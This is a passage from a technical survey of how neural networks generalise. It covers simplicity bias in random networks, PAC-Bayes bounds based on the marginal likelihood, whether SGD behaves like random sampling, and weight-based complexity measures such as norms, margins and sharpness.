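A network can do badly on unseen inputs because it learned the wrong function or because it failed to fit the training data. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, shows how easy it is to confuse the two in experiments with parity. The targets were parities of half the input bits, so a network had to discover which half mattered. There are 252 possible halves with 10 bits and 184,756 with 20. Paren trained transformers and fully connected networks (MLPs), and accuracy fell as the number of bits grew.

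For transformers, more training examples could lower the final accuracy when the number of training steps was fixed. Accuracy on the training set was low as well, because the transformers were learning more slowly and had not finished, so the drop did not show that more data led to poorer generalisation. The drop shrank, but did not disappear, when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data.

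A network that has not fitted its training data may have almost no generalisation gap, so its failure on parity is not evidence that complexity predicts the gap. By contrast, the LSTMs that memorised four-bit parity had no training error and a gap of nearly 50 percentage points. Franco's results may also partly reflect slow learning, since the functions with the highest errors took the longest to fit. The experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues and of Mingard, Rees and colleagues avoid this problem because their networks fitted the training rows almost perfectly.

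Paren also found that transformers coped better with wrong labels, while MLPs were better at learning complex parities and improved steadily with more data. However, the two designs differed in much more than architecture. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting, and Paren used weight decay and a lower learning rate only for them.

### The measures compared

The evidence in this table concerns Boolean targets unless it says otherwise.

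| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Evidence that it predicts error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-table entropy | An imbalance between 0s and 1s | The arrangement of the outputs | Error rises with it, but still varies widely among targets with equal entropy (Valle Pérez and colleagues) |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | Repeated stretches of the truth table | Regularity without repetition; the difficulty of parity for many networks | Error rises with it even at fixed entropy; capping it just at the target's level gives the lowest error (Mingard, Rees and colleagues) |
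| Boolean expression size | Short AND-OR-NOT formulas | Short rules that need XOR, which LSTMs can learn | Error rises with it, and a related count predicts which parities a formula-like network learns (Mingard); no test at fixed entropy |
| Average sensitivity | Dependence on many inputs | The difficulty of finding a few relevant inputs among many; differences between network designs | Error rises with it over nearly the whole range of four-input functions (Franco); overfitted LSTMs exceed the target's sensitivity (Bhattamishra and colleagues) |
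| Generalisation complexity | Changes in output one and two bits away | The difference between seven-input parity and a typical random function | Error rises with it even at fixed entropy; it compares different families of functions better than average sensitivity does |
| Boolean CSR | Large groups of neighbouring inputs with the same output | The difference between copying one input, parity and a random function | No learning curve for Boolean targets; scatter plots for handwritten digits show a similar pattern to Lempel-Ziv complexity |

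## Estimating how likely a random network is to produce a function

On simple Boolean targets, networks with a stronger simplicity bias made fewer mistakes. Researchers can measure this bias before training by giving a network random weights many times and counting how often it computes each function. The resulting probabilities also give another kind of complexity measure, based on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training labels.

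### From weights to functions

Every setting of a network's weights gives one function, but many settings can give the same function. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. If the weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero, P(f) is the probability that they produce the function f.

They estimated these probabilities for their network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. They drew random weights, ran the network on all 128 inputs, recorded the truth table, and repeated this up to 10 billion times. Some functions appeared many times. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and the same function would almost certainly never appear twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of roughly 1/(89r), so the most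 common should appear about once in 89 draws. The 89 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, so the formula contains no fitted constants. If the pattern continues down to the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws can cover fewer than ten of these.

### The simplicity-bias bound

The common functions were also simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest descriptions:

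P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as the Lempel-Ziv score. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

Anyone who knows the network's design can, in principle, work out the probability of every function and give the likely ones short codes, as Morse code does for common letters. A function with a probability of 1/1,000 needs a code of about 10 bits. That code and a description of the design together specify the function, so its Kolmogorov complexity can't be much more than 10 bits plus the length of the design's description. A function with no short description therefore can't have a high probability. This sets only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function may still be rare, but most random draws give functions whose probability is fairly close to the limit.

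Mingard, Skalse and colleagues cite a rough estimate of a, which is the number of bits needed to label every function uniquely, divided by the highest complexity score. For seven inputs, this is a little below 1. If a were exactly 1, each extra Lempel-Ziv phrase, which adds 7 to the score, would divide the upper bound on a function's probability by 128.

The bound depends on five conditions:

- The map from weights to functions must itself have a short description.
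- There must be many more weight settings than functions.
- The number of possible functions must be large.
- The map must be nonlinear, because linear maps show no such bias.
- The map must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, because their Lempel-Ziv scores are misleadingly high.

Neural networks clearly meet the first four conditions. The map can be described briefly as putting the weights into the network and running it on every input. The length of this description grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while a typical truth table needs 2ⁿ bits. The last condition is the least understood.

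Mingard, Skalse and colleagues point out that the bound has a rigorous proof only in the version that uses true Kolmogorov complexity, and only for sufficiently complex functions. They also note that the bound implies any strong bias must be towards simplicity, but doesn't explain why a network should be biased at all.

### How strong the bias has to be

In a sample of 100 million weight settings, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that all the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Plots for entropy, Boolean expression size, generalisation complexity and Boolean CSR looked similar, so the result doesn't depend on using Lempel-Ziv complexity. Because the measures correlate with one another, the plots don't show which kind of simplicity the network is biased towards.

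A slight preference for simple functions would not be enough to offset the much larger number of complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each one falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found nearly this pattern in tanh networks whose random weights had a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, so random networks mostly computed complex ones. These are the same two kinds of network that generalised very differently on simple Boolean targets.

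#### Probability and CSR on images

Valle Pérez and colleagues also looked for simplicity bias in a four-layer convolutional network that sorts images into two classes. They labelled 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images with the network at each of 250 random weight settings. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, none would ever repeat, so they couldn't estimate the probabilities by counting and instead calculated them with a Gaussian process (explained below). Labellings with a lower critical sample ratio (CSR) had higher probabilities, and the correlation was strong.

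None of these networks had been trained, so the result concerns the bias and not generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues come closer to connecting the two. They drew 20,000 random sets of parameters for a ten-layer tanh network and measured the CSR of each resulting function on 1,000 MNIST images. Raising the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 2 made high-CSR functions much more likely. When they trained similar networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger initial weights also led to more errors on new images.

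### A proof for the smallest network

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that a bias exists in the perceptron, a network with a single unit. Their perceptron multiplies each of its n input bits by a weight, adds up the results with no constant (threshold) term, and returns 1 if the sum is positive. If positive and negative weights of the same size are equally likely, then the number of 1s in the truth table takes each value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

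The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. Here are the weighted sums for two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2. The input 00 always has a sum of 0, and therefore an output of 0, so it is not shown.

| Weights | Sum for 10 | Sum for 01 | Sum for 11 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| +1, −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| −1, +2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
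| +1, +2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the four sign patterns gives a different number of 1s, and the same is true in general. Each input corresponds to exactly one group of weights, and vice versa, if the group contains the positive weights where the input is 0 and the negative weights where it is 1. The input's weighted sum is the total of all the positive weights minus the total size of the weights in its group, so the output is 1 exactly when the group's total size is smaller than the positive total. Therefore t is the number of groups whose total size is smaller than the positive total. Different sign patterns have different positive totals, except in ties that have zero probability, so they also have different values of t. There are 2ⁿ equally likely sign patterns and 2ⁿ possible values of t, one for each pattern.

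With seven inputs, each value of t, the number of 1s in the truth table, has a probability of 1/128, whereas random truth tables nearly always have t between 47 and 81. Only one function has t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. The perceptron can compute seven functions with t = 1, and these share a probability of 1/128. Far more functions have t = 64, and they also share 1/128. On average, a function with low truth-table entropy is therefore much more likely than one with high entropy.

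The theorem does not cover the bias among functions with the same number of 1s. With five inputs, the perceptron can compute 370 functions that have sixteen 1s. One of them, 0101…, copies the last input, and with normally distributed weights it is about ten times as likely as the average member of this group. Entropy can't explain this difference, since all 370 functions have the same entropy.

#### Thresholds and extra layers

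A perceptron can't compute XOR, so it is a poor model of a modern network. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues therefore also proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks, under mild conditions on the threshold terms, each added layer lowers the average entropy or leaves it the same. In experiments, large random threshold terms had a similar effect. Either change, taken far enough, biases a random network so strongly that it returns the same answer for every input, which isn't useful.

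One exception to the low-entropy bias is a perceptron without a threshold whose inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. It gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so half of its outputs are always 1 and its entropy is always at the maximum. The bias returns when the network has more layers.

Pointing (2024), in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, studied quantum neural networks, which are circuits of quantum operations with adjustable settings. Two of the designs favoured low-entropy functions but not simple functions more generally, and they generalised poorly on functions such as 0101…. However, one of the two was strongly biased towards parity and learned it well, although parity is complex by the measures Pointing used. Functions that were more probable under random settings tended to have lower generalisation error. Probability may therefore be a better guide to generalisation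 than complexity, because it depends on the particular network.

### From probability to a limit on error

For a real task, the useful quantity is the marginal likelihood P(U), which is the probability that a network with random weights labels every training input correctly. It is the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit the training set.

A network could be trained by guesswork, drawing random weights until it fits all *m* training examples. If P(U) is the probability that a single draw fits them all, this takes 1/P(U) attempts on average. A function with generalisation error ε fits *m* random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is about e^(−εm) when ε is small. A function with a high error is therefore unlikely to fit them all unless there are very many attempts, so the final error should not be much more than ln(1/P(U))/m. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and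 Berchenko, 2026) describes a similar argument, in which guesswork amounts to choosing from a limited set of functions. This set is small when the target is simple, even if the network can express far more functions.

PAC-Bayes theory makes the argument rigorous. One first fixes a distribution P over functions, called the prior, without using the training data. After training, the learner picks a function at random from a second distribution, Q. The limit on its expected error grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q, which is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over functions drawn from Q. The guesswork learner picks only functions that fit, in proportion to their prior probabilities, so Q(f) = P(f)/P(U) and the divergence is ln(1/P(U)). Since its training error is zero, the bound is

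−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

Here ε is the learner's expected generalisation error, and δ is the accepted risk that the training set is so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

Most PAC-Bayes bounds for networks compare distributions over weights instead. Valle Pérez and colleagues give a reason why comparing distributions over functions can lead to tighter bounds. Two distributions over functions are never further apart than the distributions over weights that produce them, and they can be much closer, because different weights often produce the same function.

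#### Estimating the marginal likelihood

For 10,000 images, P(U) is far too small to estimate by drawing weights and counting successes. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a result about infinitely wide networks. If the weights of such a network are random and independent, its raw outputs for any set of images follow a joint normal distribution, which is the defining property of a Gaussian process. The network's design and the variance of its weights determine how strongly the outputs for any two images correlate. P(U) is then the probability that every output falls on the correct side of zero. No simple formula gives this probability, so they approximated it with a standard method called expectation propagation.

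They checked the Gaussian process step on ten MNIST images by drawing 10 million parameter settings of a real network with two hidden layers of 784 units. The frequencies of the labellings agreed very well with the Gaussian process. They checked the expectation propagation step on sets of 1,000 inputs by comparing it with another approximation, and the two values of ln P(U) differed by less than about 10%.

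For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 MNIST images, the bound on the error was 0.134. The left side of the formula is then −ln(0.866), or 0.144, and multiplying by 9,999 gives about 1,439. If δ is 0.05, ln(2m/δ) is about 13, and subtracting this leaves about 1,426 for ln(1/P(U)). The chance that random weights label all 10,000 images correctly is therefore around 1 in 10⁶¹⁹.

This probability is tiny, but it is far higher than the 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰ chance of coin tosses doing the same. If P(U) were that low, the bound would be 50%, no better than guessing. The bound depends on the logarithm of P(U), so even large errors in the estimate change it little. Changing ln(1/P(U)) by 10% in either direction would only move the bound to about 12% or 15%. However, expectation propagation appeared to overestimate probabilities, which would make the bound too low, so the computed figure is an estimate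 rather than a strict guarantee.

#### How the bound compares with measured error

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They merged the ten classes of each collection into two, so guessing gives an error of 50%. These are the average errors and bounds after training on 10,000 images:

| Network | MNIST: error / bound | Fashion-MNIST: error / bound | CIFAR-10: error / bound |
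|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, four layers | 2.3% / 13.4% | 7.1% / 17.5% | 32.0% / 48.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 3.1% / 16.9% | 7.0% / 18.8% | 34.1% / 51.8% |

The bound ranks the three datasets correctly for both networks. It also ranks the two networks correctly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while on Fashion-MNIST their errors are almost equal. It predicts the error itself much less accurately. On MNIST it is almost six times the convolutional network's error, and on CIFAR-10 it is either barely better than guessing or slightly worse.

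They also replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones. The networks still fitted every label, and both the true error and the bound rose with the share of random labels. P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude, because random networks are much less likely to produce a labelling without structure. The bound therefore meets the minimum standard of distinguishing real labels from random ones.

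Valle-Pérez and Louis later tested the bound against seven requirements for a good predictor of generalisation. They found that it met four and had promising but inconclusive results for two, while the remaining one was beyond its scope. They also showed that, if error falls as a power of the training set size, the bound is in one sense the best possible for large training sets, up to a constant factor.

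### Does gradient descent behave like random sampling?

The bound applies to the guesswork learner, but people train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of examples. SGD could find some functions much more or less often than guesswork would.

Valle Pérez and colleagues first compared the Gaussian-process prediction with training results on a Boolean target with a Lempel-Ziv score of 84. They used two optimisers related to SGD that could fit all the training examples. How often each optimiser found a function was close to the prediction, with some scatter.

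Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, ran a much larger test. They trained a fully connected network to separate even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, and identified each learned function by its labels for 100 test images. About 10³⁰ such functions fit the training data. They trained the network a million times and drew a million functions from the corresponding Gaussian process. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's. Their average errors were close, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two methods' results also correlated well on Fashion-MNIST, film reviews and a small set of radar data, with several other optimisers.

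This is strong evidence that the two methods tend to make similar mistakes, but the test is less discriminating than the number of possible functions suggests. Both methods classified nearly all the test images correctly, and Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent. Much of the agreement may therefore come from both methods having trouble with the same few images. They also found differences between optimisers and batch sizes, which they describe as second-order effects.

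The agreement is much weaker with little training data. Pakman and colleagues compared random sampling with gradient descent in networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1. To estimate how common each accuracy level is, they used a method from statistical physics that samples weight settings while avoiding levels it has already visited often. These are the test accuracies on MNIST for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights and fitted all its training images in every case.

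| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The difference generally shrank with more data in their other networks and on Fashion-MNIST, though not at every step. Pakman and colleagues think this explains why two earlier groups reached opposite conclusions, since one used at most 32 training examples and the other used far more. The trend may also explain the close agreement with 10,000 images. But even with 600 images, random sampling made more than twice as many errors as gradient descent, so simplicity bias in random networks can't be the whole explanation.

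#### When training forgets its starting point

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested whether the effects of the starting weights persist after training. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale of its random starting weights. With SGD at a low learning rate (small steps) and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy was always above 99.5%. Training for 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, accuracy varied by only 4.3 points. With a well-tuned version of SGD, it didn't vary at all and reached 94.2%.

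The network used batch normalisation, which largely cancels the scale of the weights by rescaling the signals inside the network. The random networks therefore probably computed similar functions at every scale, and the 26-point difference came from how training changed them. If so, networks with nearly the same P(f) can generalise very differently. However, a network can keep its bias towards simple functions even if the scale of its starting weights stops mattering. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that this bias barely depends on the scale in ReLU networks.

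### Choosing the weight variance

Computing P(U) requires choosing a variance for the random weights, and the bound can depend on that choice. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a standard deviation of 10 for their fully connected network and 1 for the convolutional one. When they used a variance of 1 for a fully connected network, the bound was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, which is the wrong order. The match between the Gaussian process and training on the Boolean target was also much worse with this smaller variance.

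They also measured the variance of the weights after training and obtained values about ten times smaller than the ones they had assumed. With these values, the bounds were above 50% even for uncorrupted labels. They suggest that SGD may favour good solutions more strongly than random sampling does, but also note that the variance of trained weights need not be the best choice for the prior. The strict theorem requires a prior chosen without the training data. Trying several variances and keeping the one that best matches the measured errors makes the result partly a fit rather than a prediction.

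### What a Gaussian process leaves out

In an infinitely wide network of this kind, the correlations between outputs are fixed before training. Ordinary networks also learn features, meaning their hidden layers come to respond to patterns useful for the task, such as edges or parts of objects. The Gaussian process has no equivalent, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is unlikely to explain how feature learning improves generalisation.

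Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues distinguish between why networks with so many weights generalise at all and why some generalise better than others. Simplicity bias mainly answers the first question. Someone choosing between two trained networks needs an answer to the second, and the relevant differences may come from feature learning or the optimiser. The method still captures some effects of architecture. When they added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small region of an image, the probability of the most accurate function they found rose under both the Gaussian process and actual training.

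### Tasks that need less simplicity

Simplicity bias helps only if the target is simple in the same sense. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which this bias does harm. They replaced ReLU with an adjustable activation function made of short straight segments. An inner loop trained the network with the activation function's shape fixed, and an outer loop changed that shape to improve performance on validation data. They measured complexity by adding up every rise and fall in the network's output along straight lines between training examples.

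The new activation functions helped very little with image classification. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. When the network instead had to predict the class of the same images as a single number, for example 7 for a picture of a seven, the learned activation functions gave clearly better accuracy, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. Among the networks trained on this task, higher complexity went with higher accuracy, so a measure that favours simple functions would have ranked them in the wrong order.

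Teney and colleagues also tested 16 tabular datasets, such as spreadsheets with dates and categories, where a small change in one column can change the answer entirely. Standard networks generally did worse than decision trees on these, but networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and simple functions were still best on some. Less simplicity bias also helped with certain arithmetic-like tasks, on which ordinary networks fit the training data long before they generalise. Suitable activation functions could remove this delay.

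These results are a greater problem for complexity scores than for the marginal likelihood. A function's Lempel-Ziv or CSR score is the same whichever network computes it, and a higher score always counts as worse. The marginal likelihood depends on how well a network's bias matches the labels, so on a task with a complex target it could in principle be higher for a network with less simplicity bias.

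## Computing measures from weights, margins and the loss around them

The marginal likelihood can't distinguish between two networks of the same design that fit the same training set. A table of each network's output for every possible input would show how they differ, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR-10 images, far too many to list. Most measures for large networks start from the weights, which are much easier to work with because they are already stored in a file.

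Jiang and colleagues give formulas for the 40 or so measures they tested. Many of these come from proven bounds of the form

generalisation error ≤ training error + √(μ/m),

where m is the number of training examples and μ is the complexity measure. The proofs tend to leave large constants in μ, so Jiang and colleagues often keep only its main term, which is enough for ranking networks. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, use √(μ/m) itself, so that they can compare networks trained on different amounts of data.

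### Parameter count and VC dimension

The simplest measure is the number of weights. For a convolutional network, Jiang and colleagues compute it as

Σᵢ kᵢ² cᵢ₋₁ (cᵢ + 1),

where layer i has filters kᵢ pixels wide and turns cᵢ₋₁ channels (separate grids of numbers) into cᵢ. A layer with 3 × 3 filters and 96 channels on each side contributes 9 × 96 × 97 = 83,808.

The VC dimension of a set of functions is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split three points in every way if the points are not in a row, but can't do this for any four points. For networks, Jiang and colleagues use an upper limit on the VC dimension that is roughly the parameter count multiplied by the depth and some logarithms. With ten layers, a million weights and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, their formula limits the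 error rate to about 20 million, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Both are measures of capacity, so they can only distinguish between networks of different sizes or shapes.

### Margins and output entropy

For a training image with the correct label y, the margin is

γ(x) = f(x)[y] − max f(x)[j] over all j ≠ y.

The margin on an example is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If the scores are 7, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin is 3. A network with wide margins keeps its predictions when its inputs or weights change a little, which is why margins appear in many bounds. Jiang and colleagues use the tenth percentile of the margins over the training set, γ, rather than the minimum, which a single odd image could determine. Their complexity measure is 1/γ², so networks with wider margins count as simpler. On its own this measure is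 easy to manipulate, because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any prediction.

Output entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are:

H = −(1/m) Σₓ Σⱼ pⱼ(x) ln pⱼ(x).

Suppose two networks both give the correct class a probability of 0.9. The first divides the remaining 0.1 equally between two wrong classes, so its output entropy is 0.39. The second gives it all to one wrong class, so its output entropy is 0.33. Their losses are identical, but the second has a smaller margin because its most likely wrong class has a probability of 0.1 rather than 0.05.

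Unlike truth-table entropy, output entropy H is supposed to be high in networks that generalise well, so Jiang and colleagues use −H as the complexity measure.

### The sizes of the weights

The parameter norm is the sum of the squares of all the weights:

Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖_F²,

where Wᵢ is the table of weights in layer i. Small weights limit how steeply the outputs can change, and weight decay, which penalises this sum, often improves generalisation. (Some papers take the square root, which doesn't affect rankings.)

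The distance from initialisation is the same sum for the changes in the weights, Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ⁰‖_F², where Wᵢ⁰ contains the starting weights. Because the starting weights are random, only the changes can reflect what the network has learned or memorised from the data.

Dziugaite and colleagues use a simpler classifier, the support vector machine, to explain how a norm can track error without affecting it. This classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, using the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The vector can be small only if there is a wide gap between the classes. Such data are easy to classify, so a small norm goes with a low error. But doubling or halving the vector after training leaves every prediction the same, so changing the norm this way doesn't change the error.

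#### The product of spectral norms

A layer's spectral norm, ‖Wᵢ‖₂, is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. ReLU never stretches anything, so the product of the spectral norms limits how far a small change in the input can move the output. The measure is the product of their squares, Π ‖Wᵢ‖₂². A fuller version, the main term of a proven bound, is

(1/γ²) × Π ‖Wᵢ‖₂² × Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ − Wⱼ⁰‖_F² / ‖Wⱼ‖₂².

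Dividing by γ² corrects for some networks producing larger scores than others. Replacing the starting weights with zeros makes each term of the sum roughly the number of directions in which a layer strongly stretches its input.

The product greatly overestimates the stretching if a layer barely responds to the direction that the previous layer stretches most. It also grows quickly with depth. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product of the squared norms is about a million for ten layers and a trillion for twenty. Jiang and colleagues therefore also use d × (Π ‖Wᵢ‖₂²)^(1/d), where d is the number of layers. This gives 40 and 80 for the same two networks.

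#### Path norm and Fisher-Rao norm

A path runs from one input to one output through a single unit in each hidden layer. To compute the path norm, one multiplies the squared weights along each path and adds up the results. A large network has too many paths to list, but one can get the same sum by squaring every weight, feeding the network an input of all 1s and adding up the outputs. This works because no value in the network is then negative, so ReLU leaves them all unchanged. The path norm is large only if large weights follow one another along a path, and it doesn't change when one layer's weights are multiplied by a positive constant and the next layer's are divided by it.

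The Fisher-Rao norm also uses the loss ℓ:

((d + 1)² / m) Σₓ ⟨w, ∇ℓ(x)⟩².

The angle brackets mean multiplying each weight by the rate at which the loss changes with it, then adding up the products. The sum is the rate at which the loss on one example changes when all the weights grow in proportion. In a ReLU network without bias terms, this growth only scales the outputs, so the measure depends only on the network's depth and on the labels and outputs for the training examples. Jiang and colleagues cite a proof that the measure is a lower bound on the path norm.

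Many of these formulas assume that each layer feeds only the next one, but the most successful image networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past some layers. Dziugaite and colleagues left such networks out because it was unclear how many of the bounds apply to them. Zhang and Louis did compute the measures for one such network, ResNet-50.

### Worst-case sharpness

Sharpness measures how much the training loss can rise when the weights change slightly. The usual argument for it is that networks at flatter minima have shorter descriptions. If the loss stays low over a wide region around the weights, they can be rounded to a few digits without raising it much, so describing the network takes less information than at a sharp minimum, where the weights must be precise.

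The standard mathematical description of this is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for each pair of weights. A network with a million weights has a trillion entries. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used a cheaper measure:

100 × (max L(w + u) − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)), with |uᵢ| ≤ ε(|wᵢ| + 1) for every weight.

Here L is the training loss and u is the change to the weights. They set ε to 0.001 or 0.0005 and searched for the change that raises the loss most. They ran only ten steps of this search because each step requires evaluating the true loss, so the result is a lower limit on the maximum. They repeated the search in random 100-dimensional slices of the weight space, in case the loss rose only in a tiny part of the space.

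"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning: Generalization Gap and Sharp Minima" examined why networks generalise worse after training on large batches. On CIFAR-10, its deeper convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 89.24% with batches of 256 images and 87.26% with batches containing a tenth of the training data. Sharpness measured how far the loss could rise near the trained weights, within a region whose size was set by ε. With ε at 0.001, it was 8.7 for the small batches and 925 for the large ones. When the search was restricted to random slices of the weight space, the values were 0.95 and 25. The loss around the large-batch solutions rose steeply in only about 5% of directions. Five other combinations of network and dataset showed the same pattern. However, all six comparisons varied only the batch size, which might affect sharpness and generalisation separately.

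### PAC-Bayes measures with Gaussian noise

PAC-Bayes measures use random changes to the weights instead of the worst one. The prior P is a bell curve around each starting weight, and the posterior Q is a bell curve around each trained weight, all with the same standard deviation σ. The divergence between P and Q is then ‖w − w⁰‖² / 2σ², and the complexity measure is

μ = ‖w − w⁰‖² / 4σ² + ln(m/δ) + 10,

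where δ is, as before, the accepted risk that the bound fails. A flat minimum allows a large σ, which makes μ small. Jiang and colleagues choose the largest σ at which the noisy network's average training error is at most 10%. The bound strictly requires a σ fixed in advance, and the 10 in the formula pays for searching through up to 20,000 values.

Suppose the squared distance from initialisation is 400, σ is 0.1 and there are 50,000 training examples. The first term is 10,000, which limits the noisy network's error to about 55%. A sharper network might tolerate only σ = 0.05, which would raise the limit to 99%. Both limits apply to networks with noise added, not to the trained networks.

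To find σ, Jiang and colleagues repeatedly halve a range of candidate values. For each candidate, they add random noise several times, average the accuracy, and keep the upper or lower half of the range depending on how far accuracy has dropped. This works if accuracy falls steadily as the noise grows, as it did for almost all their networks.

Their worst-case version replaces σ with α, the largest change allowed in any weight such that even the worst combination of changes keeps the training error at or below 10%:

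μ = ‖w − w⁰‖² ln(2ω) / 4α² + ln(m/δ) + 10.

Here ω is the number of weights. The logarithm appears because the largest of a million random draws is several times larger than a typical one. The search for the worst combination follows the gradient uphill, but the gradient is almost zero at the end of training. Jiang and colleagues therefore started from slightly shifted weights, which made the search much faster.

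Replacing the starting weights w⁰ with zeros in either measure turns the distance from initialisation into the parameter norm. One can also drop the norm and use 1/σ² or 1/α² alone.

#### Magnitude-aware versions

A change of 0.01 is small for a weight of 1, but it can reverse the sign of a weight of 0.005. Magnitude-aware measures therefore scale each change to the size of the weight. The random version adds noise with variance σ′²wᵢ² + 0.001² to weight i, and the worst-case version changes the weight by at most α′|wᵢ| + 0.001. The searches work as before, and the measures are 1/σ′² and 1/α′².

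Jiang and colleagues also derive full bounds for these versions. In the random case, the main term is

¼ Σᵢ ln[(0.001² + (σ′² + 1)‖w − w⁰‖²/ω) / (0.001² + σ′²(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²)].

This sum has one term for each weight, so it tends to grow with the network's size, whatever the network has learned. The simpler measures 1/σ′² and 1/α′² avoid this problem.

### Gradient noise and the speed of training

The gradient for one training example shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that example. Gradient noise is the variance of these gradients over the training set. Jiang and colleagues measure it after the first pass through the data and again at the end of training. They describe the final value as capturing a kind of flatness. When it is low, no example's gradient differs much from the average.

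Two measures of training speed count the steps needed to reach a loss of 0.1 and the steps needed to go from 0.1 to 0.01. A theoretical argument suggests that networks that train faster should generalise better, but optimisers that adapt their step sizes are fast and usually produce networks that generalise worse, so it isn't clear in advance which direction to expect. The number of steps also depends on the batch size, because a step with 128 images uses four times as much data as a step with 32.

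### Costs and free choices

| Measure | What it takes to compute | What the user has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count, VC dimension | The network's design | Which upper limit on the VC dimension to use |
| Margin, output entropy | One pass through the training set | The percentile; when to stop training |
| Parameter norm, distance from initialisation | One sum over the weights; the distance also needs a saved copy of the starting weights | Whether to measure from zero or from the start |
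| Product of spectral norms | The largest stretching factor of every layer | Product or depth-corrected version; whether to divide by the margin |
| Path norm | One run of the network with squared weights | Whether to divide by the margin |
| Fisher-Rao norm | A separate gradient for each training example | The loss function |
| Worst-case sharpness | Many gradient steps, repeated for each candidate α | The size of the region or the permitted rise; the number of steps |
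| PAC-Bayes measures | Accuracy of many noisy copies of the network | The permitted error (10% above); the reference weights; the number of copies |
| Gradient noise | Gradients for many examples | When to measure it |
| Speed of training | A record of the training run | The loss thresholds |

Some of these choices matter little. For example, Dziugaite and colleagues' findings hardly changed when they computed the spectral norms of convolutional layers exactly instead of approximating them. The number of search steps matters more, because a short search can make a sharp minimum look flat. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a benchmark, takes only one gradient step for each batch of training examples and averages the resulting rises in loss. This takes little compute, but it follows the slope at the trained weights and can miss a steep rise further away.

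### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the rescaling that inflates a network's parameter norm can also make most kinds of sharpness as large as one likes. A network with one input, two hidden units and four weights is enough to see how. Let the weights into the hidden units be 1 and 2, and the weights out of them 3 and 1:

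f(x) = 3 × ReLU(1 × x) + 1 × ReLU(2 × x).

For x = 1 the output is 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose this is the only training example, the correct answer is 5, and the loss is the squared error. The loss is then 0.

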